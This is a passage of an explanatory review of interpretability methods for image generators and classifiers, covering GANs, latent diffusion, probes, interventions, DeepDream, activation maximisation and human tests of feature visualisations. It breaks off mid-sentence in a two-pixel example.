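# Using one AI system to interpret another: machine-assisted explanation of image generators

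## How image generators work and what an explanation of one should tell us

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures. Some generators work from random numbers alone, others from random numbers and a written prompt, and the results can pass for photographs. To make a picture, the network computes millions of intermediate numbers, and even the engineers who built it usually cannot tell by looking at them which ones relate to a tree and which to the sky. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a neural network learns, but not what it learns.

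Interpretability is the effort to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Because a network contains so many numbers, researchers often use a second machine-learning system, the *interpreter*, for part of this work. The network under study is called the *subject model*. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what the subject model computes. A label such as "this part draws trees" can sound right, and even be useful, without being faithful.

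### Classifiers, generators and the numbers inside them

Much of the practice began on image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label, such as "church". Generators work in the opposite direction and produce a picture.

Both consist of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In a convolutional network, the usual design for pictures until recently, each layer's output is a stack of small grids, say 512 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid is called a channel, and a *unit* is one channel or neuron of a layer. The numbers that a unit or a layer produces for a given input are its *activation*, which changes from picture to picture. The layer in this example has 131,072 activation values per picture, and a generator has many layers.

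A finding about the units of a classifier may not hold for a generator, even if the two networks have similar layers, because they work in opposite directions. A classifier turns an image into a label, so it can discard details. To return "church", it doesn't need to keep any information about the tree beside the door. A generator producing the same scene has to create every visible leaf of that tree from its activations.

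### The generative adversarial network: one pass

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator, G, turns a *latent code* z, a compact list of random numbers, into a picture G(z) in a single pass through its layers. Different latent codes give different pictures.

Training needs a second network, the discriminator D, which is itself a classifier. It takes a picture and returns the probability that the picture is a real photograph and not the generator's work. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police. In mathematical terms the training procedure adjusts both networks on one quantity, which D's updates push up and G's updates push down:

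E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real photograph and E stands for an average over many examples. The quantity rises when D gives real photographs a probability near 1 and generated pictures a probability near 0. It falls when D mistakes G's pictures for photographs. Ideally, the generated pictures end up with the same statistical distribution as the photographs, and D can do no better than return one half for everything. After that, only the generator is needed to make pictures.

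This design is convenient for an interpreter. We can split the generator at any layer and write it as two functions, r = h(z) and x = f(r). The layers before the split, h, turn the latent code z into the activation r, and the layers after it, f, turn r into the picture x. Each latent code gives one r at a given split, and each r gives one picture.

### The latent diffusion model: many steps

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for making pictures from text, as *ResDiT* (2025) notes in its review of the field. They start from noise and remove it a little at a time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation this takes by working on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, instead of on its pixels.

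An autoencoder compresses the pictures. Its encoder turns a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns the grid back into a picture that looks nearly the same. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a typical case in which a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 4 numbers each, so 4,096 numbers replace 196,608 colour values. Unlike a GAN's latent code, this grid has a spatial layout.

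To train the denoising network, engineers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The timestep t sets how much of the mixture z_t is noise, from almost none to all of it. The network receives z_t, t and the prompt c, and estimates the noise as ε_θ(z_t, t, c). Training reduces the average squared difference between this estimate and the true noise, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖².

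Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from a latent of pure noise. At each *denoising step*, the network estimates the noise in the current latent, and the sampling procedure uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner latent. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a picture in one pass. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 steps for earlier models that worked on pixels.

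The prompt influences every denoising step. A text encoder turns it into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, these vectors reach the denoising network through *cross-attention*. Each position in the grid produces a query, and each word vector produces a key and a value. The position then receives a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights where the query and key match best. A position in the upper left can therefore weight the word "tree" heavily while its neighbours weight "sky".

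Two kinds of network do the denoising. The older is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again. The newer is the transformer, the design behind language models, which cuts the latent into patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a transformer could replace the U-Net. Both remain common in research on explanations because people can download models that use them. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL contain U-Nets, and Stable Diffusion 3 contains a transformer.

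A diffusion model produces far more activations for an interpreter to read than a GAN does. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) uses a version of Stable Diffusion with 24 transformer blocks and 28 denoising steps. Generating one picture therefore involves 672 combinations of block and step, each with its own activations for every patch of the latent, in addition to the activations in the text encoder and decoder. An explanation of a diffusion model has to identify the denoising step as well as the location in the model.

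*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes another type of generator besides GANs and diffusion models. Autoregressive models produce a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces text. The public does not know which type some leading commercial systems are. OpenAI declined to specify whether its Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data and safeguards but not the architecture. Outsiders cannot read the activations of such models, so findings about open generators may not apply to them.

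### A tree beside a church

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses a running example that works for both kinds of generator. A generator trained on photographs of churches produces a picture with a tree next to the building. What inside the generator accounts for the tree?

**Does some unit vary with the tree?** To test for this correlation, a researcher can generate a thousand images of churches, mark the tree pixels in each, and look for a unit whose activation is high where there are trees and low elsewhere. Such a unit is a good candidate, but it might respond to anything green, or to the ground beside a wall, where trees happen to grow in photographs of churches.

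A unit that correlates with trees may still predict them poorly. If it is high for every tree but equally high for hedges and ivy, its average differs between pictures with and without trees, but a high value in a new picture could come from any of the three. Conversely, two units may predict trees well together even if neither tracks them closely alone. Suppose both units rise and fall with the brightness of the scene, and a tree appears exactly when the first is higher than the second. Comparing the two then always shows whether there is a tree.

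**Can the tree be predicted from the activations?** This is a question about readability. Researchers usually test it with a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a property from a subject model's activations. They train the probe on some of the pictures and test it on the rest.

Bau and colleagues observe that a GAN's activations r hold everything the later layers need to produce the picture, so they must include the information that a tree will be there. A sufficiently powerful probe could find the tree by imitating those layers and inspecting the result. But the researchers want to know *how* r encodes the tree. We learn more about that when a very simple probe succeeds, such as a weighted sum of the activations, because the information must then be in an accessible form. With a diffusion model, the timing is informative too. If a probe predicts the tree at an early step, while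 the decoded latent is still a blur, that is evidence that the activations already carry something about the tree.

A probe's success is not evidence that the generator uses what the probe found. Perhaps village churches in the training photographs have trees and city cathedrals do not. A probe can then predict the tree from the stonework, even though changing the stonework would not remove the tree. Alternatively, the activations may encode the tree accurately, but the later layers may not use that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025), which studies a classifier, argues that activations can also drive an output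 even where a probe reads little from them.

To test whether certain units cause the generator to draw trees, we can *intervene* by changing their activations and observing the output. We split the activations r into those of the units of interest, r_U, and the rest, r_rest, so the ordinary picture is f(r_U, r_rest). Switching the units off gives f(0, r_rest), and forcing them to a fixed high value k gives f(k, r_rest). If switching them off removes a tree and forcing them on adds one, with the latent code unchanged, then those units contribute to trees.

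This is the strongest evidence of the three, but it still needs careful interpretation. Setting activations to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If half the church disappears along with the tree, the result shows only that the intervention disrupted the network. A sensible control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen units. A negative result is also ambiguous, since other units may do the same work. In a diffusion model, later steps can also restore the tree, especially if the prompt mentions one. Even if only the tree disappears, the experiment shows that the units affect whether a tree appears, but not how the network produces its bark and leaves.

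### What people want the explanations for

How much of this evidence someone needs depends on their purpose. If a generator keeps leaving the same smear across its pictures, an engineer trying to fix the fault needs to know which units cause it, so that they can be switched off. *Steering*, an intervention that pushes the output towards a chosen attribute, also requires knowing what causes what. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *DreamReader* that prompts give limited control, and that small changes of wording can alter a picture dramatically. Someone who only wants to steer can manage without a correct account of what a unit means, as long as the intervention works and does not disturb the rest of the picture.

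To stop a forbidden picture halfway through the denoising steps, a company needs a probe that predicts reliably on new prompts. For this kind of monitoring, it matters little whether the probe detects a cause of the forbidden content or a by-product.

The most demanding purpose of an explanation is to check what the generator has learned. Bau and colleagues give the example of a door, which can appear on a building but not on a tree. An explanation should tell us whether the generator contains anything that corresponds to doors and buildings, or only patterns of pixels. Prakash and colleagues raise the case of biased or hateful output, where an auditor would want to know what in the model produces the bias. Correlation and prediction can both help answer these questions, but a faithful answer must include what the network does with the information.

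### Three jobs for an interpreter

An interpreter can *propose* what a part of the network means. DeepDream, Google's 2015 program, does this for image classifiers by altering a picture until a chosen layer responds more strongly, and a person then guesses the meaning from the result. An interpreter can also *label* the part. A segmentation model, which assigns an object class to each pixel, can mark the trees in a thousand generated images of churches. A program can then match the marks to units and label the best match "tree". An interpreter can also *judge* whether a test succeeded, for instance by counting the tree pixels before and after an intervention.

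One system may do several of these jobs. Bau and colleagues use a single segmentation model to label the units and score the interventions. Yamamoto and colleagues use three models. One writes questions and answers about the pictures, a second answers such questions from the activations, and a third grades the answers.

Using the same segmentation model to label units and to check those labels can hide the model's errors. Suppose the model misclassifies hedges as trees. It will label a hedge unit "tree", and when someone switches that unit off, it will detect fewer trees. The intervention did change the picture, but the label is still wrong. A person looking at the pictures could catch the mistake, and so might a second segmentation model, unless it was trained on the same mislabelled hedges.

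## DeepDream and pictures optimised to excite a network, 2009–2017

A researcher can study what a unit of a classifier responds to by finding the photographs in a large set that activate it most. But if the top pictures all show a tree beside a church wall, the unit may respond to either. *Activation maximisation* instead starts from an image, often random noise, and changes its pixels step by step to make the unit respond more strongly. A person then looks at the result, the *optimised image*, and guesses what the unit detects. Much of the literature calls this method "feature visualisation".

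### Climbing towards a stronger response

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and its name. They look for the picture

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the list of pixel values and h(x) is the unit's activation. The length ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, stays at a fixed number ρ. Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of several layers, so they climb. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight changes during training, can equally well compute the gradient of h with respect to the picture. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter. Each update moves the pixels a little way along it:

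x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

where η is the step size. In training, the weights change to suit the pictures. Here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

In a simplified example, a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The starting picture (0.1, 0.1) gives an activation of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The gradient is (2, −1), so the activation rises if the first pixel gets brighter and falls if the second does. With a step size of 0.1, the first update gives the picture (0.3, 0.0) and an activation of 0.6. The second gives (0.5, −0.1) and an activation of 1.1, and each further step adds another 0.5.

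Without a fixed length, the climb in this example would never stop. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescale the picture after each update to the average length of the training examples. For the toy unit, the best picture of length ρ is ρ(2, −1)/√5, a scaled copy of the unit's weights. The same holds for any first-layer unit, so the search finds nothing there that we couldn't get by looking at the weights. It becomes useful deeper in the network, where several nonlinear layers separate the unit from the pixels.

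A search can also fail to start. At (0.1, 0.3), the toy unit's weighted sum is −0.1, so ReLU returns zero. Small changes to the pixels don't change that output, so the gradient is zero and the picture stays the same. Erhan and colleagues avoid this by maximising the weighted sum before the nonlinear function.

The researchers studied two small networks that had learned without labels: a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders. The training pictures were handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural images. For each unit, the researchers ran the search from nine random starting points, and most searches ended at roughly the same pattern. When they fed each optimised image to the other units, it mostly excited only the unit they had made it for.

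Erhan and colleagues made an early comparison between optimised images and an intervention on a generator. They held one unit of a deep belief network at 1 and let the network generate pictures. These samples looked like training examples, whereas the optimised images for the same units looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit better, because all the other units contribute to a generated sample. Optimisation already had trouble with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, where different starting points led to different patterns, and they doubted that a unit in a higher layer would have one simple picture in large images.

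### Why the search finds noise

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They adjusted a picture I to maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c(I) is the network's score for class c and the second term penalises extreme pixel values.

They used the score rather than the probability that the network returns, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all classes. A search can raise the probability of "lion" just by lowering the scores of the other classes. But *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that a picture maximising the score for one antelope, the hartebeest, is likely to raise the score for another, the impala. Such a picture may not show what distinguishes the two.

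Without a penalty for unnatural images, a search for pictures that excite a network tends to produce images no person would recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, including white static labelled as a lion.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels, a common input size at the time, consists of 154,587 values, and the search can change each one independently. A change of one brightness level in 255 is invisible, but if every value moves in whichever direction raises the network's response, the tiny gains can add up to a large one without any object appearing.

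That doesn't explain why the noise is so fine-grained, but Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) offer a tentative explanation in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Among first-layer units that respond to edges, they found an average activation of 90 for the five that respond to the coarsest patterns and 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. To use both, the next layer may need larger weights on the fine-pattern units. Backpropagation multiplies by those weights as it works back to the pixels, so fine detail would receive the biggest changes. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to the layers that shrink the grid of activations, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect.

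The remedy is a *regulariser*, a penalty or constraint that steers the search towards pictures that look more like photographs. Yosinski and colleagues apply theirs after every step, as x ← r(x + η ∂h/∂x), where r is the regularising operation. They tried four operations. The first shrinks all pixel values slightly, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating, and the second blurs the picture. The third blanks out faint pixels, and the fourth blanks out pixels that contribute little to the activation. The researchers ran 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the results, so the outcome depended partly on their judgement of which pictures were recognisable.

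Still, the optimised images revealed a response to flowers that photographs had missed. One channel of their classifier responded most strongly to dog faces, and the nine photographs that activated it most contained no flowers. Its optimised images showed traces of flowers, and the channel responded when someone held a flowery blanket in front of the webcam.

### DeepDream

DeepDream is a form of activation maximisation that starts from a photograph and raises the activations of a whole layer instead of one unit. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, Alexander Mordvintsev, then on Google's SafeSearch team in Zurich, wrote the first version one night in May 2015. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented it to the public that June in *Inceptionism* (2015).

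The notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* contains the whole procedure:

1. Choose a photograph and a layer of a trained classifier. The notebook uses GoogLeNet, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.
2. Shrink the photograph to the smallest of four sizes, each 1.4 times as large as the one before.
3. Shift the picture by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction, and run it through the network as far as the chosen layer.
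4. Change the pixels so as to increase half the sum of the layer's squared activations, then undo the shift. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times.
5. Enlarge the detail that has appeared, add it to the photograph at the next size up, and go back to step 3. Stop at full size.
6. To get an endless "dream", zoom in by 5% and use the result as the next photograph.

The quantity in step 4 does most of the work. Write a_k for each activation in the layer:

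L = ½ Σ a_k², so ∂L/∂a_k = a_k

The gradient with respect to each activation is the activation itself. The notebook therefore needs only one line here, which copies the layer's activations into the place where its gradient belongs. Backpropagation then gives the change to the picture:

∂L/∂x = Σ a_k ∂a_k/∂x

Suppose that for a photograph of a cloud, a bird unit has an activation of 0.4, a dog unit 0.1 and a car unit 0. The update changes the picture to increase the bird unit's activation, with a weight of 0.4, and the dog unit's, with a weight of 0.1. The car unit has no influence. The bird unit's activation is then higher, so it has a larger weight in the next update, and repeated updates turn a faint resemblance in the cloud into a detailed bird.

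With the new objective and the same step size, the two-pixel unit's activation rises by half at each step, from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.225, whereas ordinary activation maximisation raises it by a fixed amount. Google's code prevents runaway growth by rescaling each step to the same average size, but the bird unit still has four times the weight of the dog unit.

Mordvintsev and colleagues summarise the procedure as an instruction to the network: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The tutorial *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016) calls the results "hallucination-like visuals", and Miller compares them to faces seen in the moon and to the effects of LSD. The word "hallucination" describes how the pictures look. In ordinary use, the classifier leaves the photograph unchanged. The extra eyes and birds come from a program that runs the classifier repeatedly and alters the photograph each time.

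The patterns that appear depend heavily on which layer is enhanced. Units in low layers respond to edges and their orientation, so enhancing a low layer covers the photograph in strokes and simple ornaments. Enhancing higher layers produces eyes, animals and buildings. The patterns also depend on the photograph. Towers and pagodas tend to appear along horizons, and birds and insects tend to appear in leaves.

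The training data also affects what appears in the picture. ImageNet includes 118 breeds of dog, according to Miller, and the cat in Mordvintsev's first experiment grew extra pairs of eyes and dog-like features all over its body. Such a picture gives a fair impression of how complex a layer's patterns are, but we can learn little from it about any one unit, because all the active units in the layer change the picture at once.

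The most useful example in *Inceptionism* came from the older kind of search, which starts from noise and optimises the image for a single class. The researchers ran this search for dumbbells, requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The resulting images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggest that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

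A classifier with this fault could still score well on test photographs if someone was holding the dumbbell in most of them, so accuracy alone might not expose it. After seeing the optimised image, an engineer could test for the fault by photographing dumbbells on the floor, and arms without dumbbells, and comparing the scores. Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test, so we don't know how much the classifier relied on the arms.

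Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka built DeepDream to examine classifiers by making pictures. Their July code release, *DeepDream* (2015), describes it as a visualisation tool for understanding what each layer of a network has learned. The pictures are evidence about GoogLeNet and similar networks, not about how image generators work.

We also can't apply the same search unchanged to a generator. A classifier takes a picture as input, so a person can look at the optimised input, but a GAN takes a latent code, which looks like any other list of random numbers. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) worked out several further changes the method needs for a diffusion model.

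### One network as the instrument for viewing another

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced a generator to the method as the interpreter. They used a trained generator to supply the pictures, while the model being interpreted was still usually a classifier.

Their generator, G, reverses part of a classifier called CaffeNet. One of CaffeNet's later layers, fc6, turns a photograph into 4,096 activations, and G learns to reconstruct the photograph from them. G is trained to make the rebuilt picture match the original pixel by pixel, produce similar activations in a fixed comparison network, and be indistinguishable from a real photograph to a discriminator.

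To view a unit h of a subject model Φ, the researchers search over the generator's input code y:

y* = arg max (Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖)

The generator turns the code into a picture, and the subject model turns the picture into an activation. The gradient passes back through the subject model to the picture, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and only the code's 4,096 numbers change. The penalty is small (λ = 0.005). The researchers also keep each number within the range that real photographs produce, which substantially improves the pictures.

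Searching over the code works better than searching over pixels because one change to the code alters many pixels together. The choice of layer matters for the same reason. Generators that reverse CaffeNet's earlier, convolutional layers produced repeated fragments. The researchers suggest that this happens because each number in such a code governs only a small region, so the search has to adjust every region without information about whether the picture should contain one robin or four.

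In *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks* (2016), Anh Nguyen and colleagues used the code from fc6, a layer of an image classifier, to produce images of candles, table lamps and birds that look almost real. They concluded that the classifier had learned the overall structure of objects. Three of them had earlier suggested in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that classifiers often ignore this structure and learn only telltale features such as colour or texture.

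This conclusion holds only if the structure comes from the classifier. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives a formula that makes the problem easy to see. Leaving out a term for random noise, it describes the search as

x ← x + ε₁ ∇log p(c|x) + ε₂ ∇log p(x)

where p(c|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and p(x) measures how much x looks like a natural picture. The first term moves the picture towards the class, and the second moves it towards realism. In the 2016 method, the generator supplies the realism. If the result has crisp feathers, the classifier may respond to feathers. Or it may respond only to an orange breast, and the generator, having learned from photographs, may add feathers to anything with the colours of a bird.

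Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2016 by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. For the first classifier's altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and rejoined them in random order. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They then used the same generator to visualise units in all three classifiers. The units for ordinary classes often gave coherent, natural-looking pictures, while those for altered classes gave cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail.

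This is good evidence that the generator can show what a classifier has learned, even when that is very unlike a photograph. It is weaker evidence that any particular detail in a picture reflects the classifier. The new classifiers had to separate blurred birds from sharp ones, so their training favoured detecting blur. An ordinary classifier may not respond to the background or the shape of a foot, and those details can then come from the generator alone.

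A further experiment tested units whose pictures lacked a whole, centred object. The researchers took five such classes, including school buses and tabby cats, and moved the photographs that showed the whole object into new classes. After retraining, the pictures for the new units showed complete buses and standing cats. Photographs of the whole object had made up only 2% of the original school bus class, against 31% of the table lamp class, whose pictures had come out well from the start. The incomplete objects therefore seem to reflect the training photographs rather than a weakness of the generator.

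The generator clearly did shape the result in other respects. Picture quality fell as the subject model's design became less like CaffeNet's. Human and animal faces came out badly, even though the classifier being examined, which Yosinski and colleagues had released, has a channel that responds reliably to faces. The classifier may therefore detect things that are missing from the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their search settings for the quality of the pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture excites a unit and how recognisable the picture is.

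The pictures can still be a good source of guesses. The 2019 survey describes a network that writes a one-sentence caption for a picture. When the researchers searched for pictures that would produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds. They followed this up, as no one did with the dumbbells, by using Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still included a bird.

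Later researchers have used stronger generators in the same role. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until Stable Diffusion draws a picture that excites chosen units of a classifier. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid a separate search for each picture by training an autoencoder to arrange its codes around two centres, one for high activation and one for low. They then move a photograph's code towards one of the centres and have a diffusion model draw the result. They do this for units of artificial networks and for regions of the human visual cortex. A generator that can draw almost anything convincingly makes it even harder to tell which details come from the subject model.

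### What each regulariser costs

Olah and colleagues arranged all these methods on a scale by how tightly they restrict the picture. Unrestricted search is at one end and produces noise. Choosing real photographs from a dataset is at the other end, and gives natural-looking pictures that can still contain accidental associations, such as a tree beside a church wall. Stronger restrictions make the pictures more realistic but also let in more of these associations.

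The mildest restrictions limit fine detail, either by blurring the picture or by penalising *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Both also weaken real edges, which a unit may well respond to. Another method is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random before each step (DeepDream uses shifts). Noise that depends on the exact position of each pixel then loses its effect, while objects still excite the unit. Learned generators such as the one from 2016 give the most photographic results, but it is uncertain whether the details come from the generator or the network being studied.

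Olah and colleagues made their own pictures of GoogLeNet, a classifier, without a learned generator. They combined random shifts, rotations and rescaling with a change of coordinates. They adjusted the strengths of the waves, from broad to fine, that add up to the picture, rather than its pixels, and scaled the waves to carry equal energy. They also separated colours that tend to vary together. The same pictures still excite a unit most, but the change of coordinates affects which of them the search is likely to reach and greatly reduces the noise.

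*SALVE* (2025) still combines the older tools of total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. It applies them to the entries of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, has learned from a subject model's activations.

A single optimised picture can mislead, even when it is clear. For one GoogLeNet unit, optimising one picture produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several pictures at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, and the only feature they all shared was fur. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close to those of dog fur.

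The penalty can push unrelated things into the pictures just to make them different. Someone still has to decide what the pictures have in common. Olah and colleagues, like everyone else in these years, judged this by eye; systematic tests with human viewers began only in 2020.

The method could not explain some units at all. One responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and no single label fits all three. Units like this led Olah and colleagues to doubt that a single unit is the right thing to explain. They also optimised pictures for random combinations of units, and found that these combinations often seemed meaningful too, though less often than single units did. They admitted they had almost no idea how to choose the meaningful combinations. They wrote that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

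## Do optimised pictures explain? Tests from 2020 to 2025

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimised images separate the cause of a unit's response from whatever usually accompanies that cause in photographs. If so, someone who has studied a unit's optimised images should be good at predicting how the unit will respond to a new photograph. In 2020, researchers began to test such predictions for units inside a network. All of these experiments were on image classifiers, not generators.

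### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah's group had studied, and made its optimised images with that group's 2017 method. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and had to pick the one that excited the unit strongly.

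The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials when the reference images were optimised and in 92% when they were ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images scored close to that. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

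A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly exciting image, participants scored 73% if it was a photograph and 64% if it was optimised. With the full set of eighteen, they scored 91% for photographs and 72% for optimised images. The 72% is ten points below the result for the same arrangement in the first experiment, so the exact score for optimised images is uncertain, but participants did better with photographs in every arrangement. People who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't. It also made little difference whether the units were chosen at random or because their optimised images looked especially clear.

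Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural pictures, which seems right. A more serious limitation is that a person can pass this test without knowing what causes the unit's response. Suppose a unit responds to trees, and all its reference photographs show a tree beside a church wall. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit detects walls will still choose a photograph of a church with a tree over one of a boat.

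### Covering part of a photograph

In response to comments on the first study, the same group designed a harder test, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who thinks a tree unit detects walls should do badly on this test, because they would choose the copy that shows the wall and hides the tree, which is the wrong answer.

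The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each person one kind of reference image or none. Participants who saw optimised images were right in 67% of trials. Those who saw ordinary photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch were right in between 66% and 67%. Those who saw no reference images were right in 60%. Only the difference between having reference images and having none was statistically significant, so optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did.

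Even the gain over no images is modest. A simple rule, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, is right 63% of the time without any knowledge of the unit.

This counts against the claim that optimised images are especially good at revealing causes, though the task may be too coarse to detect a small advantage. A fixed-size square often can't cover exactly the part that matters, and accuracy tended to be higher where the two copies differed more in activation. The partly blurred photographs pointed people directly to the important patch, but they were no more helpful than the rest. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points above the recruits. Results also varied greatly between units. One unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together was easy, but people did little better than chance on many others.

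### Do optimised images excite the usual units?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a classifier can alter it so that its optimised images show almost anything, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered network.

Their check needs no human participants. If an optimised image explains how a classifier processes photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as those photographs do. The researchers used the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for one known class. They ran optimised images and photographs through the network and compared the activations in every layer by rank correlation, which measures whether the same units are most and least active in both cases.

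Two photographs of cats never produce identical activations, and a cat and an aeroplane have some activations in common. The researchers therefore put the result for each layer on a scale between these two cases:

score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_opt is the similarity between an optimised image and photographs of its own class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of one class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose, as a made-up example, that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3. If the optimised cat image correlates with cat photographs at 0.32, the score is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

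In the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to zero. In those layers, the activations for an optimised cat resembled those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes did. The similarity rose only in the last third, where it eventually had to rise because the search had optimised the image to excite the cat unit at the end of the network.

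The comparison gives every unit in a layer the same weight, including units that respond to the sofa behind the cat, so an optimised image without a sofa would lose some similarity. But this seems unlikely to bring the score down to nearly zero if the image activated the cat-related units in the usual way. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They add that a high score wouldn't prove that it does, because two images can produce similar activations in a layer for different reasons.

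### What the maximum tells us about everything else

The same researchers also asked when optimised images are *guaranteed* to be informative. They treat a unit as a function f that takes a picture, whose d pixel values each lie between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly, so a user has the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. The user then tries to predict f(x) for any other picture x from this information.

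A trivial way to do this is to guess the midpoint between f_max and f_min every time. The error is then never more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem is that no method can be guaranteed to do better, even if the user knows that f is a neural network trained on data. For any method and any such f, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with the same four facts, for which the largest error is at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2. This also holds if the user knows that f is monotonic, or that it is made of flat pieces joined together. A second theorem covers the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The four facts can't guarantee a correct answer to that either, for any of these kinds of function.

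A picture with two pixels is enough to see why. Suppose the user even knows that the unit computes a weighted average:

f(x₁, x₂) = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂, with a between 0 and 1

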